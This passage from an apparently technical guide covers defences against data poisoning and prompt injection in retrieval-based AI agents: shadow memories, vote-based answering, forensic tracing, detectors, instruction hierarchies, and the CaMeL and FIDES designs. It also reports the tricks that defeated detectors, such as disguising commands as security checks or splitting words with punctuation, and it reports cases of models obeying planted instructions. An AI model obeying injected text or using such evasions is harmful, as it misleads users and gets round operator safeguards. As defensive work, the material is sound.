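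A shadow memory can test the records together. It is a copy of the live memory that receives new entries first, while the agent keeps working from the live one. Before a batch moves to the live memory, the application asks a fixed set of questions with each copy, using tools that record the agent's actions without carrying them out. If the answers or actions differ, someone reviews the batch. The desk could reuse its refund questions with the 33-day-old test order. The comparison would still catch fragments that arrive weeks apart, because the last one changes the answer. It will miss a triggered record if none of the questions contains the trigger, and it will also flag genuine policy changes. *MemPoison* doesn't test a shadow memory, so the expected benefit is inferred from how the method works.

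### Search trusted and untrusted text separately

Limiting who can retrieve a passage can reduce the harm from planted text that passes the entry checks. Applications usually store an author and trust level with each passage and search only the permitted ones. This restriction has to apply before the ranking. If the application ranks all passages, takes the top five and then deletes the forbidden ones, planted passages can fill all five places and leave the model with no evidence. If a support desk restricts tickets to the customers who wrote them, however, it can no longer reuse a solution from one customer's ticket to help another.

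An operator that needs other customers' tickets can limit how many enter B's prompt. If the prompt has room for ten passages, one search could supply the eight best help articles and another the two best tickets. An attacker's tickets would then fill at most two places, however many were planted. A cap for each customer is weaker, because an attacker can open more accounts. The quota doesn't keep planted passages out entirely, and one that calls the thirty-day rule outdated may still be enough to mislead B.

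Several defences look for suspicious groups among the passages that the search returns. Xu and colleagues describe two methods for finding passages with weak support. TrustRAG clusters the passages, and GRADA connects related ones in a graph. Both depend on a measurable difference between planted and genuine text. An attack that plants only one document, such as CorruptRAG, forms no cluster. A filter that removed large groups of near-identical passages could also delete the correct refund rule, because twelve genuine help articles about refunds would form a cluster.

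PoisonedRAG puts the expected question at the start of each planted text. Zou and colleagues tried to stop the planted text from matching by having GPT-4 reword each question in five ways before the search. The success rate of the simple version of the attack fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The search compares meanings, and rewording a question doesn't change its meaning, so it still returned 83% of the planted texts on Natural Questions.

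Retrieving fifty passages instead of five helped more, lowering the attack's success on HotpotQA to the 41% mentioned earlier. But success rose again when the researchers planted more texts, and a longer prompt costs more for every question, including harmless ones.

Checking whether the passages are relevant gave similarly modest protection. Self-RAG trains a model to assess the texts it retrieves, and CRAG uses a separate small model to score them. PoisonedRAG succeeded 70% to 87% of the time against these systems, compared with 90% to 99% against a basic retrieval system. A planted text about refunds is highly relevant to a question about refunds, so a relevance check is unlikely to reject it.

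### Answer from each passage alone

Another approach is to assume that some planted passages will reach the model and limit how much each can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such defense, RobustRAG. The application gives each retrieved passage to the model in a separate call, with the question and an instruction to say "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. It then combines the answers. A planted passage can completely corrupt the answer from its own call, but the model never reads it alongside the other passages, so it can't make the model disregard them.

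For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the application takes a majority vote over the answers, one from each passage. Suppose it retrieves k passages and an attacker plants k′ of them, pushing out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine passages and leaving k − k′. If the leading answer among the remaining genuine passages is ahead by more than k′ votes, the attacker can't change the result, because the planted passages can add at most k′ votes to another answer. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question.

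Suppose the support desk retrieves ten passages about the refund period. Seven state thirty days, one old ticket states fourteen days, and two don't mention a period. In the worst case, the lowest-ranked passages all state thirty days, so each planted passage displaces a correct vote.

| Planted passages | Votes for thirty days | Votes for fourteen days | Votes for one year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
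| 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | Thirty days wins |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | Thirty days is guaranteed |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Thirty days is guaranteed |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Thirty days wins, but without a guarantee |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | One year wins |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | One year wins |

The genuine lead is 4 − 1 = 3, which doesn't exceed the number of planted passages. The attacker could have had all three planted passages support fourteen days, tying the vote at four each.

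In PoisonedRAG's standard test, k is 5 and the attacker plants five texts for each question. If the search returns all five, every passage is false, so asking the model about each one separately still gives the attacker a five-to-nothing vote. Raising k to ten isn't enough, since five planted votes would at best tie with five genuine ones. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, the guarantee disappeared when five of ten passages were planted. When k is small, even one planted text is a problem. In the earlier coffee machine example, k was 3, and after the attack the prompt contained the planted ticket, the correct help article and a ticket about a kettle that gave no rule, so the vote would be one to one.

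The desk's quota can set the limit on planted passages that the guarantee needs. If customers' tickets can fill at most two of ten places, k′ is at most 2, provided that the help articles are genuine. The live application doesn't know which votes are planted, but each planted passage can change the lead by two votes, by taking one from the right answer and giving one to a wrong answer. An answer that leads by more than 2k′ votes would therefore have won without the planted passages. The desk could pay refunds automatically when an answer leads by more than four votes and send closer votes to a member of staff. In the example, the lead is six without an attack, so the refund is automatic. Two planted passages reduce the lead to three, so a member of staff decides.

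### Combine answers in free text

Most answers are free text, and a program can't easily tell that "thirty days" and "a month from purchase" are votes for nearly the same thing. Xiang and colleagues offer two ways of combining such answers. One extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. For short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer.

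If eight passages produce an answer, the threshold is 1.6, so a false keyword from one planted passage is removed. If two planted passages contain the same false keyword, it passes, and the model has to choose between the true and false keywords. If only five passages produce an answer, the threshold is 1, and one planted passage is enough. The published settings therefore may not protect a small collection.

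The other method has the model compute next-token probabilities separately for every passage at each step, and the application adds them up. A probability is never more than 1, so k′ planted passages can close a gap between the totals of the two leading tokens by at most k′. If the gap is larger than that, the planted passages can't change which token is chosen. This method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

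Xiang and colleagues tested both with one planted passage among ten, on samples of 50 to 100 questions and with small models from 2023. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, planted commands succeeded 66% of the time with Mistral-7B and 97% with Llama-2-7B when RobustRAG was not used. False passages succeeded 80% and 76% of the time. With RobustRAG, no attack in the study succeeded more than 15% of the time. The answer was guaranteed to be correct for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, 31% to 38% of RealtimeQA questions with short answers, and 26% to 36% of Natural Questions. The remaining answers may be right too, but there is no proof that an attacker couldn't change them. Computing the guarantee requires the correct answer, so an operator can measure it on a test set but not for a customer's live question.

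Without an attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on short questions by at most seven percentage points. Putting three passages in each group instead of one removed that loss but weakened the guarantee, because one planted passage can corrupt its whole group. The loss was larger on longer texts. With Mistral-7B and keywords, the quality score for generated biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Xiang and colleagues leave open how to handle questions that require facts from several passages. A refund decision may be one of these, since the general rule and an exception for faulty goods could be in different articles. The desk could use the vote to establish the refund period and compare it with the order date in ordinary code.

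*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) extends the idea to web search, where a document's rank gives some information about its reliability. It builds a graph linking documents that contradict each other, then keeps the largest set without a contradiction, preferring higher-ranked documents. For large collections, it samples documents according to their reliability and combines the resulting answers. *ReliabilityRAG* also proves robustness under stated assumptions, and reports better resistance to attacks than earlier methods and high accuracy when there is no attack.

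Its use of ranking shouldn't be copied without thought. An attacker would struggle to push a new website to the top of a major search engine, but a ticket that repeats the expected question can easily rank first in a small company's store. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues refused to treat rank or date as reliable. At the desk, the trust level in the provenance label would be a better measure of reliability.

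### Trace an answer to the passage behind it

Some planted text will get past all of this, so the team needs a way to find it. The application should log the complete prompt and output of every model call, along with each passage's identifier, version, and position in the prompt. Logging only the list of passages that the search returned isn't enough, because the application may have dropped some of them before it built the prompt. The team also has to keep the logs for longer than it usually takes to notice a problem. If storage or privacy rules make that difficult, it can keep the identifiers for a year and the full text for a few months, although nobody can repeat a call exactly once its text is deleted.

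Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, use such a log to find the words responsible for a bad answer. Their method, RAGCharacter, needs no access to the model's internals. It works through masking and replay, which means that it blanks out part of the saved prompt, runs the model again and checks whether the bad answer disappears:

1. It first looks for a retrieved passage that contains the bad answer, and masks only the matching words. If the answer changes, the search can end after one extra call.
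2. Otherwise it masks up to five whole passages, one at a time, and picks the one whose removal weakens the bad answer most.
3. Inside that passage it tests up to five sentences and up to twelve shorter phrases.
4. It shortens the best phrase in up to six steps to find the smallest part that still matters.
5. If the bad answer persists, it keeps the mask in place and repeats the process, for three rounds at most.

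In their illustration, a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city, and a third falsely claims that Sydney is the capital. Masking the passages one by one points to the third, and the later steps find the false claim inside it. Replaying the saved prompt also keeps the retrieved passages fixed. In a live system, editing a stored passage changes what the search returns, so the bad answer may disappear even if the edited text didn't cause it.

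Cui and Liu tested the method on five kinds of poisoning and six models, including GPT-5-mini. They report that, of the methods they compared, it best balanced finding the planted text with not wrongly flagging other text. Earlier work identified only whole passages. Xu and colleagues list RAG-Forensics, which traces malicious outputs to the responsible passages, and *Who Taught the Lie?*, which scores each passage's responsibility from retrieval and response signals. When a planted sentence is part of a useful document, finding the exact words lets the operator remove that sentence and keep the rest.

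In its default form, the method investigates only answers whose text matches a retrieved passage, so a wrongful refund accompanied by a polite, uninformative reply wouldn't trigger a search. To catch this case, the desk would have to define the event as "B ordered a refund after thirty days". The method also has difficulty when several planted passages can each produce the answer, because masking one of them doesn't change the answer. Repeating the process helps, but three rounds would probably leave some of five planted texts in place.

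### Delete the copies as well

Removing the right records works well when the investigator knows which they are. In *MemPoison*, taking the planted records out of the agent's context turned 96% of the bad answers from direct attacks into correct ones, 92% of those from triggered attacks and 89% of those from combined attacks. But that experiment removed the records from one saved context. In a running application the same claim may also exist in other forms, and each needs its own treatment:

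| Copy | Why it survives | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passages and vectors in the search index | The application may delete the document and leave the index unchanged | Delete by document identifier, then search for the claim to check |
| Summaries and case notes | They mix the planted claim with genuine facts | Write them again from the sources, without the planted one |
| Saved replies | The store treats each as a separate entry | Quarantine every reply whose prompt contained the planted text, and restore the harmless ones |
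| Cached answers | The application returns them without calling a model | Clear every cached answer that the log connects to the planted text |
| Skills and configuration files | They may load in every session without a search | Restore a version from before the attack |
| Backups and synchronised sources | The next restore or synchronisation adds the text again | Remove it at the source and block its identifier from returning |

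The team can do this search using the labels on model-written text, which list the entries in each output's prompt. Starting from the planted text, they can collect every output that had it in the prompt, then every output that had one of those in the prompt, and so on until the list stops growing. The list will include some outputs that don't repeat the false claim, because a model can have a claim in its prompt without repeating it. Staff or a program can check each item and restore those that don't contain the claim. A keyword search would be a poor substitute because copies may word the claim differently, such as "a year", "twelve months" or "an extended period".

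### From a bad refund back to the ticket

Suppose that two months after a customer planted the false one-year rule, an accountant notices that the desk has refunded a coffee machine bought nine months earlier. The team can work backwards in these steps:

1. Stop automatic refunds, and copy the store, B's notes and the logs before anyone deletes anything. Someone who deletes the suspicious ticket first may also delete the evidence of what it influenced.
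2. Open the log of the call in which B ordered the refund. The prompt contained A's summary of the customer's request, the help article with the thirty-day rule, a ticket about cleaning the machine, and an old reply by B that mentions one year.
3. Replay the saved prompt with a refund function that only records orders. B orders the refund in 8 of 20 runs. Without the old reply, it does so in none of 20. If the reply had no effect and the true rate were still 40%, the chance of that result would be 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. After only three runs it would be 22%, so a single replay proves very little.
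4. Replace A's summary with a plain refund request and replay the prompt again. B still orders the refund in 7 of 20 runs, so the injection didn't come through A.
5. Read the label on the old reply. It lists the entries that B had in its prompt when it wrote the reply, and one of them is a ticket that claims a one-year refund period. Replaying that earlier prompt with and without the ticket confirms that the ticket is the source. Its label gives the account, the time and the web form through which it arrived.
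6. Search forwards from the ticket. At the rates in the earlier invented test, it reached B's prompt for 150 questions a month, and B followed it in 60 of them. Over two months that makes 300 prompts and about 120 wrong decisions, and copies of the claim in saved replies will have added more.
7. Delete the ticket and every saved reply that repeats the rule, write the affected notes again, clear the cached answers, and make sure that the next synchronisation doesn't bring the ticket back.
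8. Look for other tickets from the same account and for similar claims from other accounts. An attacker who planted one complete rule may also have planted fragments of another.
9. Run the refund questions from the marker test on the cleaned store. With 300 questions and no wrong refund, the true rate is probably below 1% for questions of that kind. If B makes mistakes, compare them with the run from before the attack, because B may also be too generous without any planted text.

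Independently of the trace, staff should check every refund that the desk has made since the ticket arrived and that fell outside the thirty-day period. The payment records will include cases missing from the trace because the logs are incomplete or the claim reached B through a copy that nobody found. The desk should write to customers who received the false rule in a reply, because it can't delete the replies from their mailboxes and some of them will quote the rule in their next ticket.

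## Make the models harder to instruct through data

Even a well-screened store will sometimes pass a hostile ticket to model B, and the damage then depends on B's obedience rate. An operator can try to lower that rate by changing how the prompt presents untrusted text, choosing a model trained to resist injected commands, or adding a second model that detects or deletes them. Most of the impressive published scores for these methods come from tests on fixed lists of attacks, and several methods failed almost completely once researchers designed attacks against them.

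### Mark the untrusted text

The simplest method changes only the prompt. The application puts markers around the retrieved passages and tells the model to treat everything between them as material to read, never as instructions. If the markers are always the same, an attacker who knows them can write the closing marker inside a passage, and whatever follows will seem to the model to come from the operator. Using new random markers for each request prevents this.

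Some versions change the text itself, either by putting a special character between all the words or by converting the passage to Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Every token of the passage then looks different from the operator's text. Encoding only works if the model can decode reliably, so it suits strong models better than the cheap ones that often read outside text first.

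Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) report in *CommandSans* that, in earlier work, Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, cut attack success from more than 50% to less than 2%. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads the real task last. Both methods depend on the model giving the markers or the repeated request more weight than the wording of the untrusted text, and experiments on role tags by Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt that it will.

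### Train the model to rank its sources

In instruction-hierarchy training, developers show a model many examples of conflicting instructions from sources of different rank and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. The system prompt usually ranks above the user, and the user above text from tools. Das and colleagues report that an early version improved the protection of system prompts by 63%.

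This works only if the application puts each text in the right place. Many applications paste retrieved passages into the user's message, which gives a stranger's ticket the same rank as the user's own words. The support desk should deliver the passages as search tool results, and A's summary as a tool result too, because it contains a customer's words.

StruQ, short for structured queries, imitates the parameterised query in SQL. The application puts the instruction and the data in separate fields, marked by reserved tokens, and removes those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot fake a new field. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples with an injected instruction in the data field, where the correct answer ignores it. The later method SecAlign trains on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and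 raises the probability of the first relative to the second. In both methods ordinary code keeps the fields apart, but the model still has to learn to take instructions from only one of them. In AgentDojo, 2% of the attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, an open model trained this way.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that is a language model and keeps changing. OpenAI trains such attackers by reinforcement learning because an attack that makes an agent send an e-mail or transfer money takes many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it worked. OpenAI reports that in a copy of a public injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in 13%.

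### Detect the injection, or delete it

A detector is a separate model that reads a passage before the main model does and labels it safe or unsafe. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined four detectors in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Three (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

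Other detectors rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the passage, and flags the passage if the model doesn't return the key. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the text it read.

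A detector that blocks a whole passage can stop an agent from working. Das and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, comparing a recent detector with their own method, which deletes the suspicious words and lets the agent continue. As a control, the table also includes a model that deletes text and was trained to recognise known injections.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
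|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 46.9% | 34.7% |
| Detector that blocks the agent | 7.2% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Deletes known kinds of injection | 79.4% | 54.0% | 21.9% |
| CommandSans | 74.2% | 63.0% | 5.8% |
| CommandSans* | 77.3% | 63.8% | 3.5% |

The detector stopped every attack, but it left the agent able to do hardly anything. The detector also did poorly on unfamiliar wording. On SEP, a test that hides ordinary questions and instructions in data, 67.5% of the hidden instructions still worked, compared with 68.3% without a defence.

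CommandSans starts from the idea that data shouldn't contain instructions to an AI system, whether hostile or harmless. The researchers took 4,000 ordinary samples from public collections of instructions and tool calls, and had GPT-4 mark every phrase that told an AI to do something, but not instructions to human readers. They then trained a small classifier to identify which tokens belong to such instructions. The application deletes the tokens it identifies and passes on the rest. The training data for the starred version, CommandSans*, also included about 5,400 synthetic tool results containing instructions taken from real injection attempts, and text with random characters inserted.

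The results vary by test set. On BIPIA, which hides instructions in e-mails, tables, news and code, CommandSans lowered attack success with GPT-4o from 57.1% to 13.8%, while the starred version lowered it only to 26.5%. On InjecAgent, whose attacks begin with a standard order to ignore earlier instructions, the starred version lowered attack success from 46.4% to 4.6%, while CommandSans lowered it to 29.1%. The extra training seems to have helped mainly with attacks that resemble its examples. Averages can also hide failures on particular tasks. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 11.4% of the time without a defence and 22.1% with CommandSans. In BIPIA's code tasks, the classifier deleted the instruction but left the malicious code beside it, so attack success barely changed.

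### Why the sanitiser should be a small model

An operator could skip the training and ask a strong general model to find and remove the instructions. Das and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, using the prompt that had produced their training labels. They gave it an e-mail with two planted instructions. One was for the e-mail agent and was placed between certain tags. The other told anyone looking for instructions to skip the text between those tags. GPT-4 returned the e-mail unchanged, so the agent would have received the attack.

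A general model used this way has the same weakness as the desk's checker C. It follows instructions in whatever it reads and can output any text. The small classifier never learned to follow instructions, and it outputs only one of two labels for each token. An attacker can't instruct it to do something else but can still cause it to give a wrong label.

Expert attackers did that in a trial on an e-mail agent. They could read everything except the classifier's weights, and they could see which words it had deleted. Their e-mails succeeded 34.4% of the time against the undefended agent and 2.8% against CommandSans. Most of the successes against CommandSans came from putting hyphens or full stops inside words, which broke them into unfamiliar tokens that the classifier missed but the agent could still understand. One e-mail of 360 succeeded by rephrasing its order as a compliance rule. The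 starred version, trained after the trial, stops the punctuation trick and has an attack success rate of 1.7%, but nobody had the chance to look for new tricks against it.

The support desk could use such a sanitiser on old tickets as they pass from the store to B, because B does not need the requests in them. On a new ticket, the sanitiser could delete the customer's actual request, because the labelling rules count even polite and indirect requests as instructions.

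### What happened when the attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to success, and uses the best to write the next batch. Depending on the defence, the candidates came from gradient methods, a model trained by reinforcement learning, or a search in which a model rewrote earlier attempts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

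Ten of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, which try to keep a model from giving harmful help to its own user, failed at least 98% of the time.

| Defence | What it does | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
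| StruQ | Separate fields and training | – | Every case tried |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on pairs of answers | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | – | 71% |
| MELON | Second run with another task | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Near zero | Above 80% |

Most of the original papers reported rates near zero. The rates in the table aren't comparable with one another, because each defence has its own test. Data Sentinel's rate, for example, is how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of its own, and it was about as high as without the defence. The first two rows and Meta SecAlign's rate come from AgentDojo.

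Few of the successful texts looked like attacks. One that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's actions as a security check that had to come before the user's task, so repeating the task did not stop it. Another got past Protect AI's detector by describing deleting a file as routine record-keeping. A detector strict enough to flag such texts would also flag a lot of ordinary office mail. Against StruQ and similar training, the attacks mostly imitated a system prompt.

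The researchers gave their attackers large amounts of computing and, in the search against the detectors, each detector's confidence score. Real attackers may lack these advantages. A stranger who sends one e-mail to an employee gets no such feedback, though a customer of the support desk gets some, because B's replies show whether a ticket worked. The study therefore shows how the defences fare against a determined attacker, but does not estimate the resources such an attacker would need.

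A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list shows that the defence handles that list, and its developers have often trained or tuned it on similar texts. The defence is still useful against people who copy phrases from the internet, and the repeated templates in Khodayari and colleagues' count suggest that many attackers do. Nasr and colleagues also recommend detectors for blocking crude attempts. To test the defence against anyone with a reason to keep trying, the desk needs people to spend several days attacking its own set-up. The human attackers together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. But GPT-Red succeeded in 84% against 13% for humans, so whether people or automated attackers do better may now depend on who built the automated one.

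### How the 2026 system cards measure injection

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that collects prompt injections through public contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, uses a version with 1,810 attacks from contests in early 2026. The attacks hide instructions in material that an agent reads while coding, using tools or operating a computer, and try to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of up to 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the attackers' goals.

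The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Opus 5 comparison | Success within 15 attempts, OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

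The two columns give different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because they use different selections of attacks or different versions of the model. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared precisely, though the gap is probably too large for the selection of attacks alone to explain. The attacks also date from months before Astra's release, so nobody wrote them with Astra in mind.

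OpenAI reports better results from its own test. Astra withstood 99.79% of the indirect injections that GPT-Red generated, up from 96.23% for Sol, and 99.99% of attempts by a user to override the operator. But OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so the test attacker may resemble the training attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also cautions that the same kind of figures for Sol measure success in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

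Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against adaptive attackers, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the largest safety gains for agents were in resistance to injection. In the browser test, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, that result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2.3%.

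Such results can include protection outside the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on the preceding version, Opus 4.8, running as a browser agent, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with Anthropic's safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. An operator who calls the model from other software should find out which of those safeguards come with it. Results also depend on whether the browser test reports the percentage of attempts that succeeded or the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is always at least as high.

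None of these scores separately measures attacks through text from a retrieval store, for which the tool-use scenarios would be the closest match. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered injection only with known attacks on connectors. OpenAI has since retired that test and one on search because recent models score close to the maximum.

OpenAI built a new test of how models respond to messages from other models. An agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board where other agents have left instructions, for example to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in normal use. The test also leaves out agents that work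 for the same user in the same program, as the desk's A and B do.

### One per cent, a hundred times

If an attack succeeds in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 1% rate may be acceptable for accidental errors, but an attacker can repeat the attack with little effort.

Real attempts aren't independent, as Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so many of the later attempts go to targets that have already proved difficult. In an extreme case, an attack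 that works 20% of the time in one scenario out of twenty, and never in the others, has an average success rate of 1%. After a hundred attempts on each scenario, it will have succeeded in only 5% of them.

An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect. Suppose the first 20 attempts each have a 1% chance of success, and the attacker then uses the replies to find a wording with a 5% chance. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 99%. The operator can't tell from a single-attempt score which of these cases applies, so the test should let the attacker read the replies and record the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts against the same goal.

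Once an attacker has planted text in a database, it can be retrieved repeatedly without further work from the attacker. At the invented rates used earlier, one planted ticket reached B's prompt for 150 questions a month. Even if B obeyed it only 1% of the time, the attack would succeed 1.5 times a month on average, whether or not the cases are independent.

### A false statement gets through

None of these methods stops knowledge poisoning. A ticket that falsely states that the refund period is one year contains no instruction for CommandSans to delete, and the instruction hierarchy has no conflict to resolve unless the operator's prompt states the real period.

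System-card scores don't cover this either, because they count agents that follow injected instructions. A strong model that resists open instructions can still treat a forged notice as true, as Codex's model did in Wang and Mannby's trials. The desk should therefore repeat the test with both the command marker and the fact marker whenever it changes a model or a prompt, and report the two obedience rates separately. Stating the thirty-day rule in B's system prompt would help with that one rule, but the desk would have to update the prompt whenever the rule changes.

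### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. In the statements described at the start, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OWASP also doubt that it can be fully solved inside the model.

The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 is more hopeful, and the trend partly supports it. Within about eight months, the lowest attack success rate for Claude on Gray Swan's tests fell from 33.6% in ten attempts to 2.0% in fifteen, though the attacks may have changed. But some known attacks still work, and testing can't give the guarantee that a parameterised query does. Nasr and colleagues write that the most any evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

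## Limit what a hijacked model can do

Model B will probably still follow the instructions in a planted ticket sometimes, so the operator also needs to limit what B can do afterward. Several designs enforce those limits in ordinary code, because a ticket's wording can't make the code skip a check.

### A model with tools that never reads the text

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, runs the tools and stores the results. When a user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the parts work together like this:

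1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the e-mail and store it under the name VAR1.
3. The controller does so. The privileged model sees the name VAR1 but none of the e-mail's text.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
5. The controller puts the e-mail into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as VAR2.
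6. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

If the e-mail contains an order to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads the order, and it can't delete anything. It can still write a false summary, and the user will read it.

The protection ends as soon as free text from the quarantined model reaches the privileged one. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them before passing it on. He called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake can let untrusted text through.

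The pattern also has a flaw, which he learned of two years later from researchers at Google DeepMind. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has planted an instruction there, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

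### CaMeL checks where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a DeepMind paper, introduced CaMeL to close this gap. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python using only the user's request, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter records which earlier values each value came from and who may read it, and it checks a policy before each tool call.

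Suppose the user wants to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder. The program fetches the e-mail, has a quarantined model extract an address from it, and sends the reminder to that address. The interpreter records that the address came from an e-mail, which is untrusted. The policy always allows the program to fetch e-mail, but it allows sending only to a trusted recipient. If the user's policies list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the assistant asks the user whether to send it.

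Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in the implementation. When a program fails, CaMeL returns the error to the privileged model, which writes a new program. This loop runs outside the interpreter, so an error message that depends on untrusted data can influence the next plan without carrying a label. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce this risk, but there is no formal guarantee that the censoring works.

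The same study tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policies on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of them. With policies off, it completed about twice as many, but some injections succeeded.

CaMeL also takes more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that reading ten e-mails can take more than ten seconds, because each needs its own call to the quarantined model. In the company tests it cites, reusing stored plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary parsers cut time and tokens by up to half. A support desk could also write its plan by hand, since most tickets need the same few steps.

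Planning in advance works poorly for some tasks. An agent that operates a computer doesn't know what the screen will show, so its plan has to cover many possibilities. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), these plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in plans for the AgentDojo benchmark.

### FIDES labels what the agent reads

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets an agent decide its steps as it goes. Code attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made from an untrusted part becomes untrusted, as in the minimum rule for provenance labels. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev another,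 only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both:

readers(summary) = {Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

Before a tool runs, the code can check two policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the model chose the tool and its arguments from trusted data alone. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents (recipients ⊆ readers(text)).

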